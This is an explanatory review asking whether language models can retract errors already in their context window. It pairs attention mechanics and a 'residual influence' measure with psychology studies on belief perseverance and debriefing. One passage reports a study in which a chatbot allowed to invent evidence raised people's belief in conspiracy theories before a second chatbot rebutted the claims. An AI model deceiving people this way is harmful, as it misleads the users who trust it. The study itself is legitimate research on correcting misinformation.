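# Can language models retract errors already in their context window?

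## What it means to retract an error in a context window

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token based on the text so far, then adds it to the end. The context window is the text the model can use when it produces the next token. In a conversation, it holds the user's messages, any files or search results, and everything the model has written so far, including its mistakes.

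A correction is a later statement, by the user, a software tool or the model, that an earlier statement in the context is wrong. Retracting a claim means withdrawing it, and the retraction is complete only if the claim also stops influencing later reasoning. People often fail to retract claims completely, and psychologists call it belief perseverance when someone keeps a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. The way language models process text makes both complete and incomplete retraction possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether they also fall short.

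### How a model reads its own earlier words

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. In each layer, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token. Attention lets one token's state draw on the states of others. From each state, the model derives a key, used for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. Because the model has already computed the keys and values of the earlier tokens, software stores and reuses them at each step, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains.

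Attention in these models runs only backwards because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model writes from left to right and later tokens do not exist yet when it processes an earlier one. The stored keys and values of past tokens therefore never change. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a short proof. In the first layer, a token's state depends only on the token and its position, so text added afterwards cannot alter it. Each higher layer builds its states from the layer below, using only the same position and earlier ones, so its states cannot change either. If a model writes a wrong number at position 100 and an apology at position 500, the apology does not change the stored states of the wrong number.

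A correction comes after the error and does not replace it. Editing the earlier text is a different operation that may also change the states of every token after the edit, and *PatchKV* (2026) deals with the computation needed to update them. None of this applies to the bidirectional models that *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes, in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and every new token changes the states at all positions.

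An ordinary model may still be able to retract an error. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model computes the states for "Thursday" before it has read anything about Monday. It computes the states for "Monday", and for everything after, with access to both sentences, so these later states can encode that Thursday is out of date. When the model then continues the phrase "To confirm, the meeting is on", it may rely on either set of states, and Ding argues that the architecture alone does not determine which. In eight of the nine models in this test, the retracted sentence raised the odds of the old day against the new one by a factor of roughly 2 to 10, compared with a text in which only a dinner had been on Thursday. Attention-blocking tests traced this effect to different positions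 in different models. A model can show the effect and still write "Monday", because the odds of "Thursday" can rise without making it the more likely answer.

The earlier text can also make a correction less effective. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a bare note giving the right answer fixed 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when nothing came before it, but only 23.3% when the model's own reasoning was in the context. Even without the note, the model fixed fewer errors when its reasoning was present (8.5%, compared with 21.4%), but most of the gap remains after accounting for this difference.

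### Three standards of retraction

Saying that a model has retracted an error could mean at least three things. The weakest is that the model says it was wrong. A stricter standard is that it gives the right answer when someone asks directly. The strictest is that the error no longer affects tasks that depend on it.

An invented example shows how a model could meet the two weaker standards and fail the strictest. An online shop uses a model to serve customers, and the model writes that shipping is free on orders of 100 dollars or more. The shopkeeper replies that the threshold is 50 dollars. The model apologizes and admits the mistake. When asked for the threshold, it answers "50 dollars". Later it draws up the bill for a 60-dollar order and adds a shipping fee. The bill doesn't mention a 100-dollar threshold, but the fee makes sense only if that is the threshold.

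An old value in the context window can turn up in an answer about something else. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) read a shop's settings file with a free-shipping threshold of 100. They lowered the threshold to 50 without telling the agent, which then answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. This was not a failed retraction, because nobody had corrected the agent.

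A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models rarely take back a wrong answer on their own, even when they can recognize the same mistake in a separate conversation. Such a model can answer correctly when asked afresh without ever admitting the error. The reverse, in which a model rejects an error but is still influenced by it, is more worrying for anyone who relies on corrections. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Contextual Drag*, where they suggest that rejecting a faulty draft may be only a "local judgment" that doesn't stop the draft from shaping the reasoning that follows.

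In recent work, the clearest split between direct answers and dependent tasks comes from errors in a model's training, not in its context window. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained false facts into models and then trained the true ones back in. After this repair, the Qwen models that had learned false capitals preferred the true capital 96.4% to 100% of the time. But in a game that tested decisions built on those facts, they scored only 6.5% to 17.1%, down from 81.1% to 93.5% before the repair. Models that had never learned the false facts still scored at least 82.9% after the same repair training. The result was less clear in a Llama model, where the repair training also hurt versions that had never learned anything false. These findings about training may not carry over to text in a context window, but they are a good reason not to take a right answer to a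 direct question as proof that the error has gone.

Testing the strictest standard requires questions whose answers depend on the error but don't mention it. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) used an early version of this test. It put a false statement in the context, such as "Water itself is highly toxic", and asked questions that were less and less directly related to it: whether water is poisonous, whether thirsty people want to drink water, and whether life started in water. Accuracy fell on all three types of question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) calls such a question a "downstream-reasoning probe", because the answer should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier claim or only stated it.

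### Residual influence

To say how much of an error survives its correction, one needs three measurements of the same model on the same task. Each counts error-consistent answers, meaning answers that would be right if the error were true, like the shipping fee on the 60-dollar order. N is the rate of such answers when the error never appeared in the context. E is the rate when the error appeared and nobody corrected it. C is the rate when it appeared and a correction followed. Residual influence is the share of the error's effect that remains:

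R = (C − N) / (E − N)

The fraction is the effect that remains after the correction divided by the full effect of the error.

In an invented example, a model without the error in its context gives the error-consistent answer 10% of the time (N = 10%), perhaps because it is a natural mistake. With the error in the context, the rate rises to 50% (E = 50%). After a correction, it falls to 22% (C = 22%). The error added 40 percentage points and 12 of them remain after the correction, so R = 12/40 = 0.3.

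If R = 0, the correction has returned the model to where it would have been without the error. If R = 1, the correction has made no difference, and if R is above 1, it has made things worse. A negative R means the model has overcorrected and now gives the error-consistent answer less often than if it had never seen the error. Ding found this in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which moved away from the old value after a correction.

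R is unreliable when E is close to N, because the error had little effect to begin with and small random differences can push R to almost any value. The rates also count only error-consistent answers, not all wrong answers. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can fail to recover the right answer without still endorsing the false one. For example, a model that now gives the threshold as 75 dollars is wrong, but it is not repeating the old error.

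Published results do not always separate the two, but they can give a rough idea of R. Besides the shop example, Liu and colleagues ran 40 question-answering tasks in which an agent read a file containing a false sentence that was corrected right afterwards. In one condition the agent got no notice, in another it got an alert that the file had changed, and in a third it got the alert and had to look at the old and new lines before answering. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 40. R is calculated as if every wrong answer were error-consistent, which may not be quite right.

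| Model | False text never shown | No notice | Alert only | Old and new lines shown | R, alert only | R, lines shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

With only 40 tasks, the differences between models mean little. But the gap between the two kinds of notice is large in all three models, where an alert that something had changed removed less than half of the effect.

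### The clean-context baseline

N comes from the clean-context baseline, the same model's performance on the same task when the error never appeared in the context. The simplest version, which Cheng and colleagues use, gives the model only the task. Comparing against this baseline changes more than one thing at a time, since the context with the error is also longer.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 27.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems from scratch, but only 15.5% after reading four wrong solutions to each. Accuracy also fell, to about 16 points below the fresh attempt, when Farmanfarmaian replaced the wrong solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, matched for length. The experiment had only 55 problems, too few to distinguish the effects of the two kinds of text. I think some of the loss after reading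 wrong solutions, and possibly all of it, came from the amount of extra text rather than from the errors in it.

A better baseline therefore matches everything except the error. Ding's control sentence about a dinner on Thursday does this on a small scale, since the model still reads the word "Thursday". Psychologists have had the same problem with human subjects. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked people to form an impression of a fictional man from statements about his behavior, which for some included a false report of bad conduct. The comparison group never read the false report but read a retraction of a harmless statement in the same place, so any difference between the groups was not simply a reaction to seeing something withdrawn.

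### Why zero influence is not always the right target

Deleting an error from the context brings R to zero by construction, but it also removes the information that something went wrong. This loss may not matter much for a wrong fact, but it often matters for a failed attempt at a task, because a model that returns to its original context is likely to make the same mistake again.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, observed this in small models that call software tools. When the exact text of a failed call stayed in the context, the probability of repeating the call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on a fixed set of four options. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of this harmful effect. But when the models ran freely, deleting the attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as keeping it, since the same model in the same context tends to write the same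 thing. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, found that forgetting caused a similar problem in agents that browse the web. Agents that rewrote their notes at each step tended to lose the record of a rejected action, and in 15.4% of cases they repeated the action six or more times, compared with 3.3% for agents that could only add to their notes. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, report that some practitioners keep failed actions in the context for this reason. In cases like these a negative R is desirable, because a model should be less likely to try an approach when its context shows that the approach has just failed.

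A rejected draft may also contain work worth keeping. Farmanfarmaian designed a test to make wrong solutions useful. The answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. The model reached 76.7% accuracy with the wrong solutions and zero without them. Real systems also rely on wrong drafts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it had no acceptable proof of a problem, it revised its best failed attempts using critiques of them.

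It is hard to know which parts of a failed attempt to trust. *KACE* (2026) tried keeping the steps that five conflicting attempts at a problem had in common and continuing from there, but accuracy barely changed. Cutting the shared steps too early lost useful work, and cutting them too late kept the error. Agreement between the attempts did not show that a step was correct, and the method had no other reliable way to check.

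## Experiments on people whose evidence was discredited

Psychologists who deceive people in an experiment normally tell them the truth afterward. This debriefing is meant to undo any false belief the experiment created, and in the 1970s social psychologists began to test whether it works. They gave people a false claim, withdrew it, and checked whether it still affected their later judgments. This is close to the comparison needed to measure residual influence.

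### False feedback about suicide notes

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters presented this as a test of social sensitivity and empathy, according to *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980). The experimenters then gave participants scores unrelated to their answers, telling some that they had done better than the average student, some that they had done worse, and others that they were about average (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022).

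The experimenters then gave an outcome debriefing, which is psychologists' term for telling participants that the information they received was false. They explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still strongly affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do on the task in future. Since a random score is not evidence of ability, people who had "succeeded" and people who had "failed" should have judged themselves alike after the debriefing.

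In the second experiment, other participants watched the whole session and overheard the debriefing. They also kept judging the person they had watched by the false score. Observers have no self-esteem at stake in someone else's result, so self-esteem doesn't explain why they did this.

Ross and colleagues also tried a process debriefing, which adds an explanation of how a false impression can outlast the evidence for it. This generally removed participants' false impressions of themselves. Participants may have corrected for the bias once they knew about it. But a process debriefing also tells participants what the experimenters are looking for, so some may have changed their ratings without changing their minds.

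### Beliefs that outlive the cases behind them

Anderson and colleagues asked whether the same happens when the belief is about the world in general rather than a test score, even if it rests on almost no evidence. They gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to five problems that offered a risky and a cautious option. For half of the students the successful firefighter preferred risk, and for the other half he preferred caution. The students described the relationship they saw between risk-taking and success and wrote a page explaining it.

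Two thirds of these students then read a debriefing explaining that the experimenters had invented the evidence, assigned each student to one version at random, and did not know how risk-taking and success were really related. Everyone then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters choose the risky option. A control group made the same estimates without learning which of the two firefighters had succeeded.

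Without a debriefing, students who had seen the risk-taker succeed expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 51.8 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones. Students who had seen the cautious man succeed expected successful firefighters to choose it 14.2 points less often. After the debriefing, these differences fell to 36.0 and 1.3 points, in the same directions. The gap between the two groups shrank from 66.0 points to 37.3, so 57% of it remained. On two other measures, about 71% remained.

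Because the drop was not statistically significant, Anderson and colleagues wrote that the beliefs had survived "virtually intact". This seems too strong. With only 10 to 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop, and their second experiment did find one.

That experiment tested the role of explanation with 60 students in six groups of ten. Some wrote an explanation before the debriefing, some were debriefed without writing anything, and some did neither. The table gives the gap between students who had seen the risk-taker succeed and students who had seen the cautious man succeed. The last two columns show how much of the uncorrected gap remained.

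| Measure | Gap, no debriefing | Gap, explained then debriefed | Gap, debriefed only | Share left, explained | Share left, debriefed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difference in risky choices | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Predictions about new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Estimates for new test problems | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Writing an explanation made the belief harder to undo, although the difference was not significant on the first measure alone. Beliefs also survived without a written explanation, except in predictions about new trainees, where the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

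Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. Students who had seen the risk-taker succeed often described a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Students who had seen the opposite described a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one put lives at risk. Both stories remain plausible after the two cases turn out to be fictional, and each still supports its own conclusion. In the first experiment, students who had written a general account kept more of their belief than those who had only restated the facts of the two cases. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but not significantly.

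However, no group in the second experiment wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing. The experiment therefore shows that people who explain end up with more of the false belief, but not whether explaining makes the correction less effective. Explaining may have made the belief stronger from the start, in which case the debriefing could have removed the same share of it and still left more behind.

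Anderson and colleagues accept that any single student may have been reasonable to keep the belief, since a fictional case can remind someone of a real reason for it, and that reason remains when the case is discredited. But they point out that the two groups moved in opposite directions from equally worthless evidence, and risk-taking can't both help and harm a firefighter's career overall. They also rule out misunderstanding, since students could describe the debriefing accurately afterwards and none doubted it. One student warned the experimenters that the study would fail because nobody could come to believe the opposite of what that student now believed.

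In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) told some participants in advance that the feedback they were about to get was false. The feedback still influenced their judgments. This suggests that the explanations people form before a correction are only part of the reason discredited evidence keeps its influence, because participants who had been warned had no reason to explain the feedback.

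### The warehouse fire

The experiments described so far asked people what they believed. Other experiments had people reason about a story after part of it was corrected. People often keep using the original, incorrect information in their inferences even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. According to the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai, the usual test uses a fictional report of an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. This test dates back to work by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow in 1988 and by Johnson and Seifert in the early 1990s.

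In Johnson and Seifert's version, participants read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. One message says that a short circuit in a closet probably started the fire, and the next reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Then a police investigator reports that the closet had been empty.

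After a ten-minute break, participants answer factual questions, then inference questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?", and finally questions about whether they noticed any correction. None of the inference questions mentions the paint or the gas. A coder who doesn't know which version each person read counts the answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, used this test to find out whether an immediate correction works better than a late one. It should if readers draw conclusions from the paint before the correction arrives and then fail to find and revise them all, as they might. The study gave 64 students a correction either in the very next message or several messages later, while a control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Students with the late correction gave an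 average of 3.5 answers that fitted the paint and gas, those with the immediate correction gave 4.0, and the control group gave 1.3. The two corrected groups did not differ significantly. Over 90% of the students in each remembered the correction, and excluding those who did not remember it did not change the pattern.

Students who read an immediate correction had little time to build on the error, and most of the details that the paint could explain came after the correction. They therefore seem to have gone back to the discredited paint when they needed a cause for the smoke and explosions.

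Merely remembering the paint and gas does not explain why students kept using them in their answers after the correction. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), one group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. In this group, 80% remembered what the shop sold, but the group averaged only 1.13 answers consistent with paint and gas in the warehouse. Students who read that the closet contained these things averaged 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one. With the shop group as the baseline, the residual influence R is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 0.83, so the correction removed less than a fifth of the effect.

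Their second experiment, with 81 students, compared a denial alone with a denial plus another cause for the fire. One group read only that the closet had been empty. A second group also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson. A control group read about the arson evidence but never about paint in the closet. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind.

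| What students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then denial and arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Arson evidence only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

With the last row as the baseline, R is about 0.92 for the bare denial and 0.23 for the denial with a new cause. These figures are rough because the baseline group saw the arson evidence and the uncorrected group didn't. Johnson and Seifert explain the difference by arguing that a bare denial leaves the explosions and oily smoke without a cause, so readers who want the story to make sense still attribute them to the paint, whereas arson gives them another cause to use instead.

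The last column shows that students who had read about the paint mentioned it directly about as often with the new cause as without it, and far more often than students who had never read about it. This count includes the students' free summaries, so some mentions may come from retelling the messages without saying that one of them was wrong. The new cause may also have helped partly by giving students something else to write, since someone who answers "arson" has less reason to mention paint, even if they still believe it was in the closet.

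The answers about paint may not all have been failures of reasoning, either. Thick, oily smoke and explosions are good evidence of burning paint and gas, so a careful reader might decide that the investigator was wrong. A high R in this story may therefore partly reflect justified doubt about the correction. A cleaner test would use an error that nothing else in the text supports.

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that warning people about the effect in advance also helps only partly. People who were told in detail how corrected information continues to influence people relied on it less, but did not stop relying on it. Ross and colleagues reported a stronger result for process debriefing, but the two are hard to compare because the warning came before a story and the debriefing came after a false score.

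Corrections can leave some of a false belief's influence behind, but for most people they are very unlikely to make it worse. A correction that strengthens the false belief is called a backfire effect, and R is then above 1. The bare denial in the table has an R of 1.08 on direct mentions, but this is only a quarter of a mention more per student. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research on backfire effects in 2020 and found widespread failures to reproduce them, even in conditions that should have favored them.

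### Rival explanations

Psychologists have offered several explanations for these results, and each makes different predictions.

One explanation is that people who have built a causal account of why something is true keep that account after the evidence is discredited. If so, the error should have more influence when people have explained it, and less when the correction supplies a new account. Information that explains nothing, like the paint in the shop across the street, should have little influence. These predictions hold up fairly well. The simplest version of the idea has trouble with the results of the immediate correction, which left students little time to build an account. It has to add that people also turn to the discredited cause later, when they come across something that needs explaining.

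A second explanation is that people may store a denial as a note attached to the original claim, which stays in memory. To understand "there was no paint in the closet", for example, a reader has to think of paint in the closet. This predicts that the claim will have some influence even when the denial comes immediately or in advance, as it did for the participants who knew that their feedback would be false. But it doesn't predict which claims will have the most influence, or explain why a new cause should help.

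Research on ordinary forgetting fits the idea that the old claim stays in memory. Bjork and Bjork argue in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (1996) that people keep up to date mainly by making old information harder to retrieve. The old information remains at nearly full strength on other tests, such as recognizing it or completing a word fragment.

A third possibility is that people fail to retrieve the correction, so they remember the paint but not that the closet was empty. This can't be the whole explanation, because Johnson and Seifert found that the paint still influenced the answers of people who remembered the correction. But people may recall the correction when asked about corrections and not while working out why there were toxic fumes. This is harder to rule out, because the questions about corrections came at the end of the test and can't show whether a student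 had the correction in mind a few minutes earlier.

These explanations can all be partly right. Someone may remember a claim and that it is false, but when they need a cause to explain what happened, they use the claim and fail to recall that it is false. A bare denial fails in this case because it gives the person no other cause to use.

### Which explanations could apply to a language model

An explanation can outlast the evidence for it without any human psychology. If a model writes a page of reasoning from a wrong number and the user then corrects the number, the page stays in the context window. Its steps still support the old conclusion, and the model can draw on them when it writes the next step. The human results suggest that an error should be harder to correct after the model has reasoned from it, and that a correction giving the right answer should work better than one that only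 says the old answer was wrong. The results in *Position Matters More Than Channel* fit the first prediction, because a note with the right answer repaired far fewer errors when the model's own reasoning was in the context.

The addendum account describes a context window almost literally, since the error stays where it was and the correction only adds text after it. Experimenters can test this account of human memory only indirectly, but it is known to be true of a model's input. The open question is how much weight the model gives the correction when it writes something that depends on it.

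The failed-retrieval explanation applies only partly to language models. People forget corrections over minutes or days, while a correction in the context window stays there word for word. But a model can still give the correction too little weight when it matters, like the student who remembers the empty closet only when asked about it. Text in the window also doesn't become harder to reach just because it is out of date. A standard transformer has no automatic counterpart to the inhibition that Bjork and Bjork describe, so the model would have to learn to use the old text less.

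Motives are the hardest explanation to apply to language models. People may defend an earlier belief to protect their self-esteem or to appear consistent. Anderson and colleagues considered whether consistency explained their results, since their students had described the relationship before the debriefing. They found this unlikely, partly because an earlier experiment with the same materials had produced the effect without asking for a description. That experiment and the observers who misjudged someone else's ability suggest that discredited evidence can keep its influence without a strong personal motive. A model could still produce text that defends an earlier answer, since its training data contains many examples of people doing so, but this would be a learned pattern of writing and would not require a wish to save face.

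## Which debriefing methods undo false beliefs

People are often still influenced by false information after being told it was false, so psychologists have tried adding more to the debriefing. They have named the false claim and said what is true, offered a new explanation, asked people to argue the opposite case, described how false beliefs persist, or had people confirm that the claim was false. The additions that work best address the specific claim. General advice about bias or memory is less effective, and in one experiment it had almost no effect on belief in a false detail that the debriefing didn't name.

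### Naming the false detail

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft, then asked questions about it. For some students, the questions falsely described a woman's gray jacket as red and the stolen wallet as a camera. The experimenters then thanked some students without debriefing them. Others got a typical debriefing, which said that the study had contained misinformation and explained why. A third group got an enhanced debriefing, which also described how memory errors happen and how they lead eyewitnesses to identify the wrong person. This version identified the camera as a false detail but never mentioned the jacket.

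About a week later, the students retook the memory test without the misleading questions. The table shows what percentage of the misled students who had accepted a false detail the first time still did.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

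The students who got the enhanced debriefing all read the same explanation of memory errors, whichever detail they had accepted, so the explanation alone can't account for the result. The study can't rule out that it helped with the camera, because every group that learned about the camera also read the explanation.

### Closing the question that the error answered

A correction can also fail because it leaves something unexplained. In the warehouse-fire experiments, a denial of the reported cause worked much better when it came with another cause for the fire. Similarly, someone who learns that their test score was assigned at random still doesn't know how good they are at the task, and the false score is the only number they have.

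McFarland, Cheam and Buehler tried to close this gap in 2007, as Miketta (2018) describes in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*. They repeated the suicide-note experiment of Ross and colleagues and told some participants that the score was false and that the test didn't measure any real ability. This "revised outcome debriefing" worked better than a process debriefing, and it was the only version that stopped participants from dwelling on their results. The standard outcome debriefing failed again. Participants who were told the test was invalid had no real score to guess, but McFarland and colleagues suspected that those who heard only that the score was false tried to guess their real one, using the false score as a starting point.

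The result suggests that people may not need to learn about belief perseverance. A process debriefing requires them to notice a bias and correct for it, which takes effort. Explaining that the test was worthless may make that effort unnecessary, but this only works when the question itself can be discarded. A wrong price or date usually has a right value, and a correction that omits it leaves the question unanswered.

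Miketta also tested the revised debriefing after more hurtful feedback about people's intelligence, attractiveness and likeability. Across five studies, the debriefing largely failed to undo the feedback's effects, some of which lasted at least a day. Most of these studies measured well-being, such as mood and self-esteem, so they show that bad feelings can outlast a correction but are weaker evidence that people still believed the feedback.

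### Arguing the opposite and explaining the bias

People who hold a belief may not think of reasons against it unless something prompts them to. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested such a prompt in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impression of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. These experiments were about weighing evidence, so they don't show whether the method can undo a belief after its basis has been withdrawn.

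Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested this method and compared it with explaining belief perseverance to participants. They had 366 people read about an invented study and two invented case studies suggesting that risk-taking firefighters are better at their jobs, then told them that all of it was made up. Afterward, 251 of them still had opinions shifted toward the false claim, and the comparison covers only these people.

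One group wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, and another read three such arguments. A third group read an explanation of belief perseverance that included an everyday example and a warning. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. Participants gave their opinion four times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking and success are unrelated. The last column shows the residual influence R at the end, with each group's starting opinion as the baseline.

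| Group | Start | After false study | After retraction | End | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 0.80 |
| Wrote counterarguments | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.46 |
| Read about perseverance | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.41 |
| Read counterarguments | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 | −0.07 |

The retraction looks especially weak in this table because the table leaves out the people it worked for. Among all 366 participants, about 65% of the shift remained after the retraction.

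Writing counterarguments and reading about the bias helped about equally, but each left more than a third of the effect in place. Reading ready-made counterarguments brought the average opinion back to roughly where it started. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people in the writing group may not have made the effort or may have struggled to think of good arguments, but they didn't measure either.

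R could be near zero even if the false study still influenced opinions, because the counterarguments may have shifted them back by about the same amount. Testing this would require another group that read the counterarguments but not the false study. If the study no longer had any influence, both groups should end up with the same opinion.

A second experiment, reported in *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024), used a fabricated article claiming that remote work makes companies more productive. Of 876 participants, 364 still held a shifted opinion after the retraction. Explaining belief perseverance and then giving counterarguments worked better than doing either alone, though the combined text was about twice as long. The experiment found no clear difference in effect between arguing that office work is more productive and arguing that remote work is no better.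 This is useful because people often know that a claim is wrong before they know what is true.

### Confirming that a claim is false

The firefighter study used a topic that few participants had thought about before. Standard debriefings seem to work less well on political topics, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's first experiments, with 1,827 people, misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. When a standard debriefing came before the questions, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, which gives an R of about 0.59. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the debriefing may have had no effect.

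In the same experiments, false claims about elections had no clear effect on the sample as a whole, but among Republicans the debriefing failed on several measures. Standard debriefings worked more consistently in a separate study of 1,739 people, which used nonpolitical myths such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check soon after the misinformation and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for the research. The text above the button repeated the correction, for example that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this debriefing improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no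 discernible effect. Clayton and colleagues conclude that their method brings people back to baseline.

These experiments can't show how much the affirmation contributed, because every group that read the fact-check also had to click the button. Debriefing people sooner doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since that change alone helped only Democrats in an earlier study. People who have just affirmed that a claim is false may also rate it as false to be consistent, or because they can tell what the researchers want. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere and whether it lasted.

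### Rebutting false claims one by one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, combined an affirmation with a much more personal correction. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot that was allowed to invent evidence argue for it. In the first study, average belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

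Participants then read that the chatbot might have used false information, and affirmed that they had probably seen some. Next, they talked to a new chatbot instance that had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to find and rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study, belief rose by an average of 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below the start. One participant's confidence in a theory about chemtrails rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

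With the starting belief as the baseline, R is about −0.43 in the first study and −0.27 in the second. A negative R would usually mean the correction had gone too far, but Costello and colleagues rated 91% of the theories false, and the rebuttals gave people good reasons to doubt something they had half believed before the study began.

The same studies include a rough version of the comparison missing from the firefighter experiment. Another group heard only a chatbot arguing against their theory, and their belief fell by 12.1 points in the first study and 12.9 in the second. Relative to where they started, people who heard the false case and then the rebuttal therefore ended up about 6 points higher in the first study and 10 in the second than people who heard only the case against. Some of the false case's influence may have survived, but the two kinds of conversation weren't equivalent.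 The rebuttal had to answer particular false claims, while the other chatbot could make the strongest case it could find against the theory.

### Remembering a claim and believing it

A debriefing can change what someone believes without erasing what they remember. The psychologist Jean Piaget had a vivid childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper. He later learned that she had made the story up, but the image stayed with him. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory.

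In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) measured belief and memory separately. They told 123 people about three real events from their childhoods and an invented one, in which they got lost in a shopping center at age five. By the end of the second interview, 13.8% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it. The interviewer then explained that the researchers had made up the event, why they had done so, and how memory can be distorted.

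Belief fell to 6.8% right after the debriefing and was 8% three days later among the 101 people who answered the follow-up. Reported memories fell more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% right after the debriefing and 6% three days later. The drop in belief was probably larger than these figures show, because the interviewers hadn't asked people who remembered the event whether they also believed it had happened. Of the 13 people who still reported a memory right after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it.

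This debriefing was ordinary by current standards, yet it worked much better than the standard debriefings about vaccines. One reason may be that most people who believed the story had little evidence for it except what the researchers told them, and they lost that evidence when the researchers admitted inventing it. Those who kept believing often had another reason, such as thinking the story was the kind of thing that would have happened in their family. People with richer false memories were also more likely to keep them.

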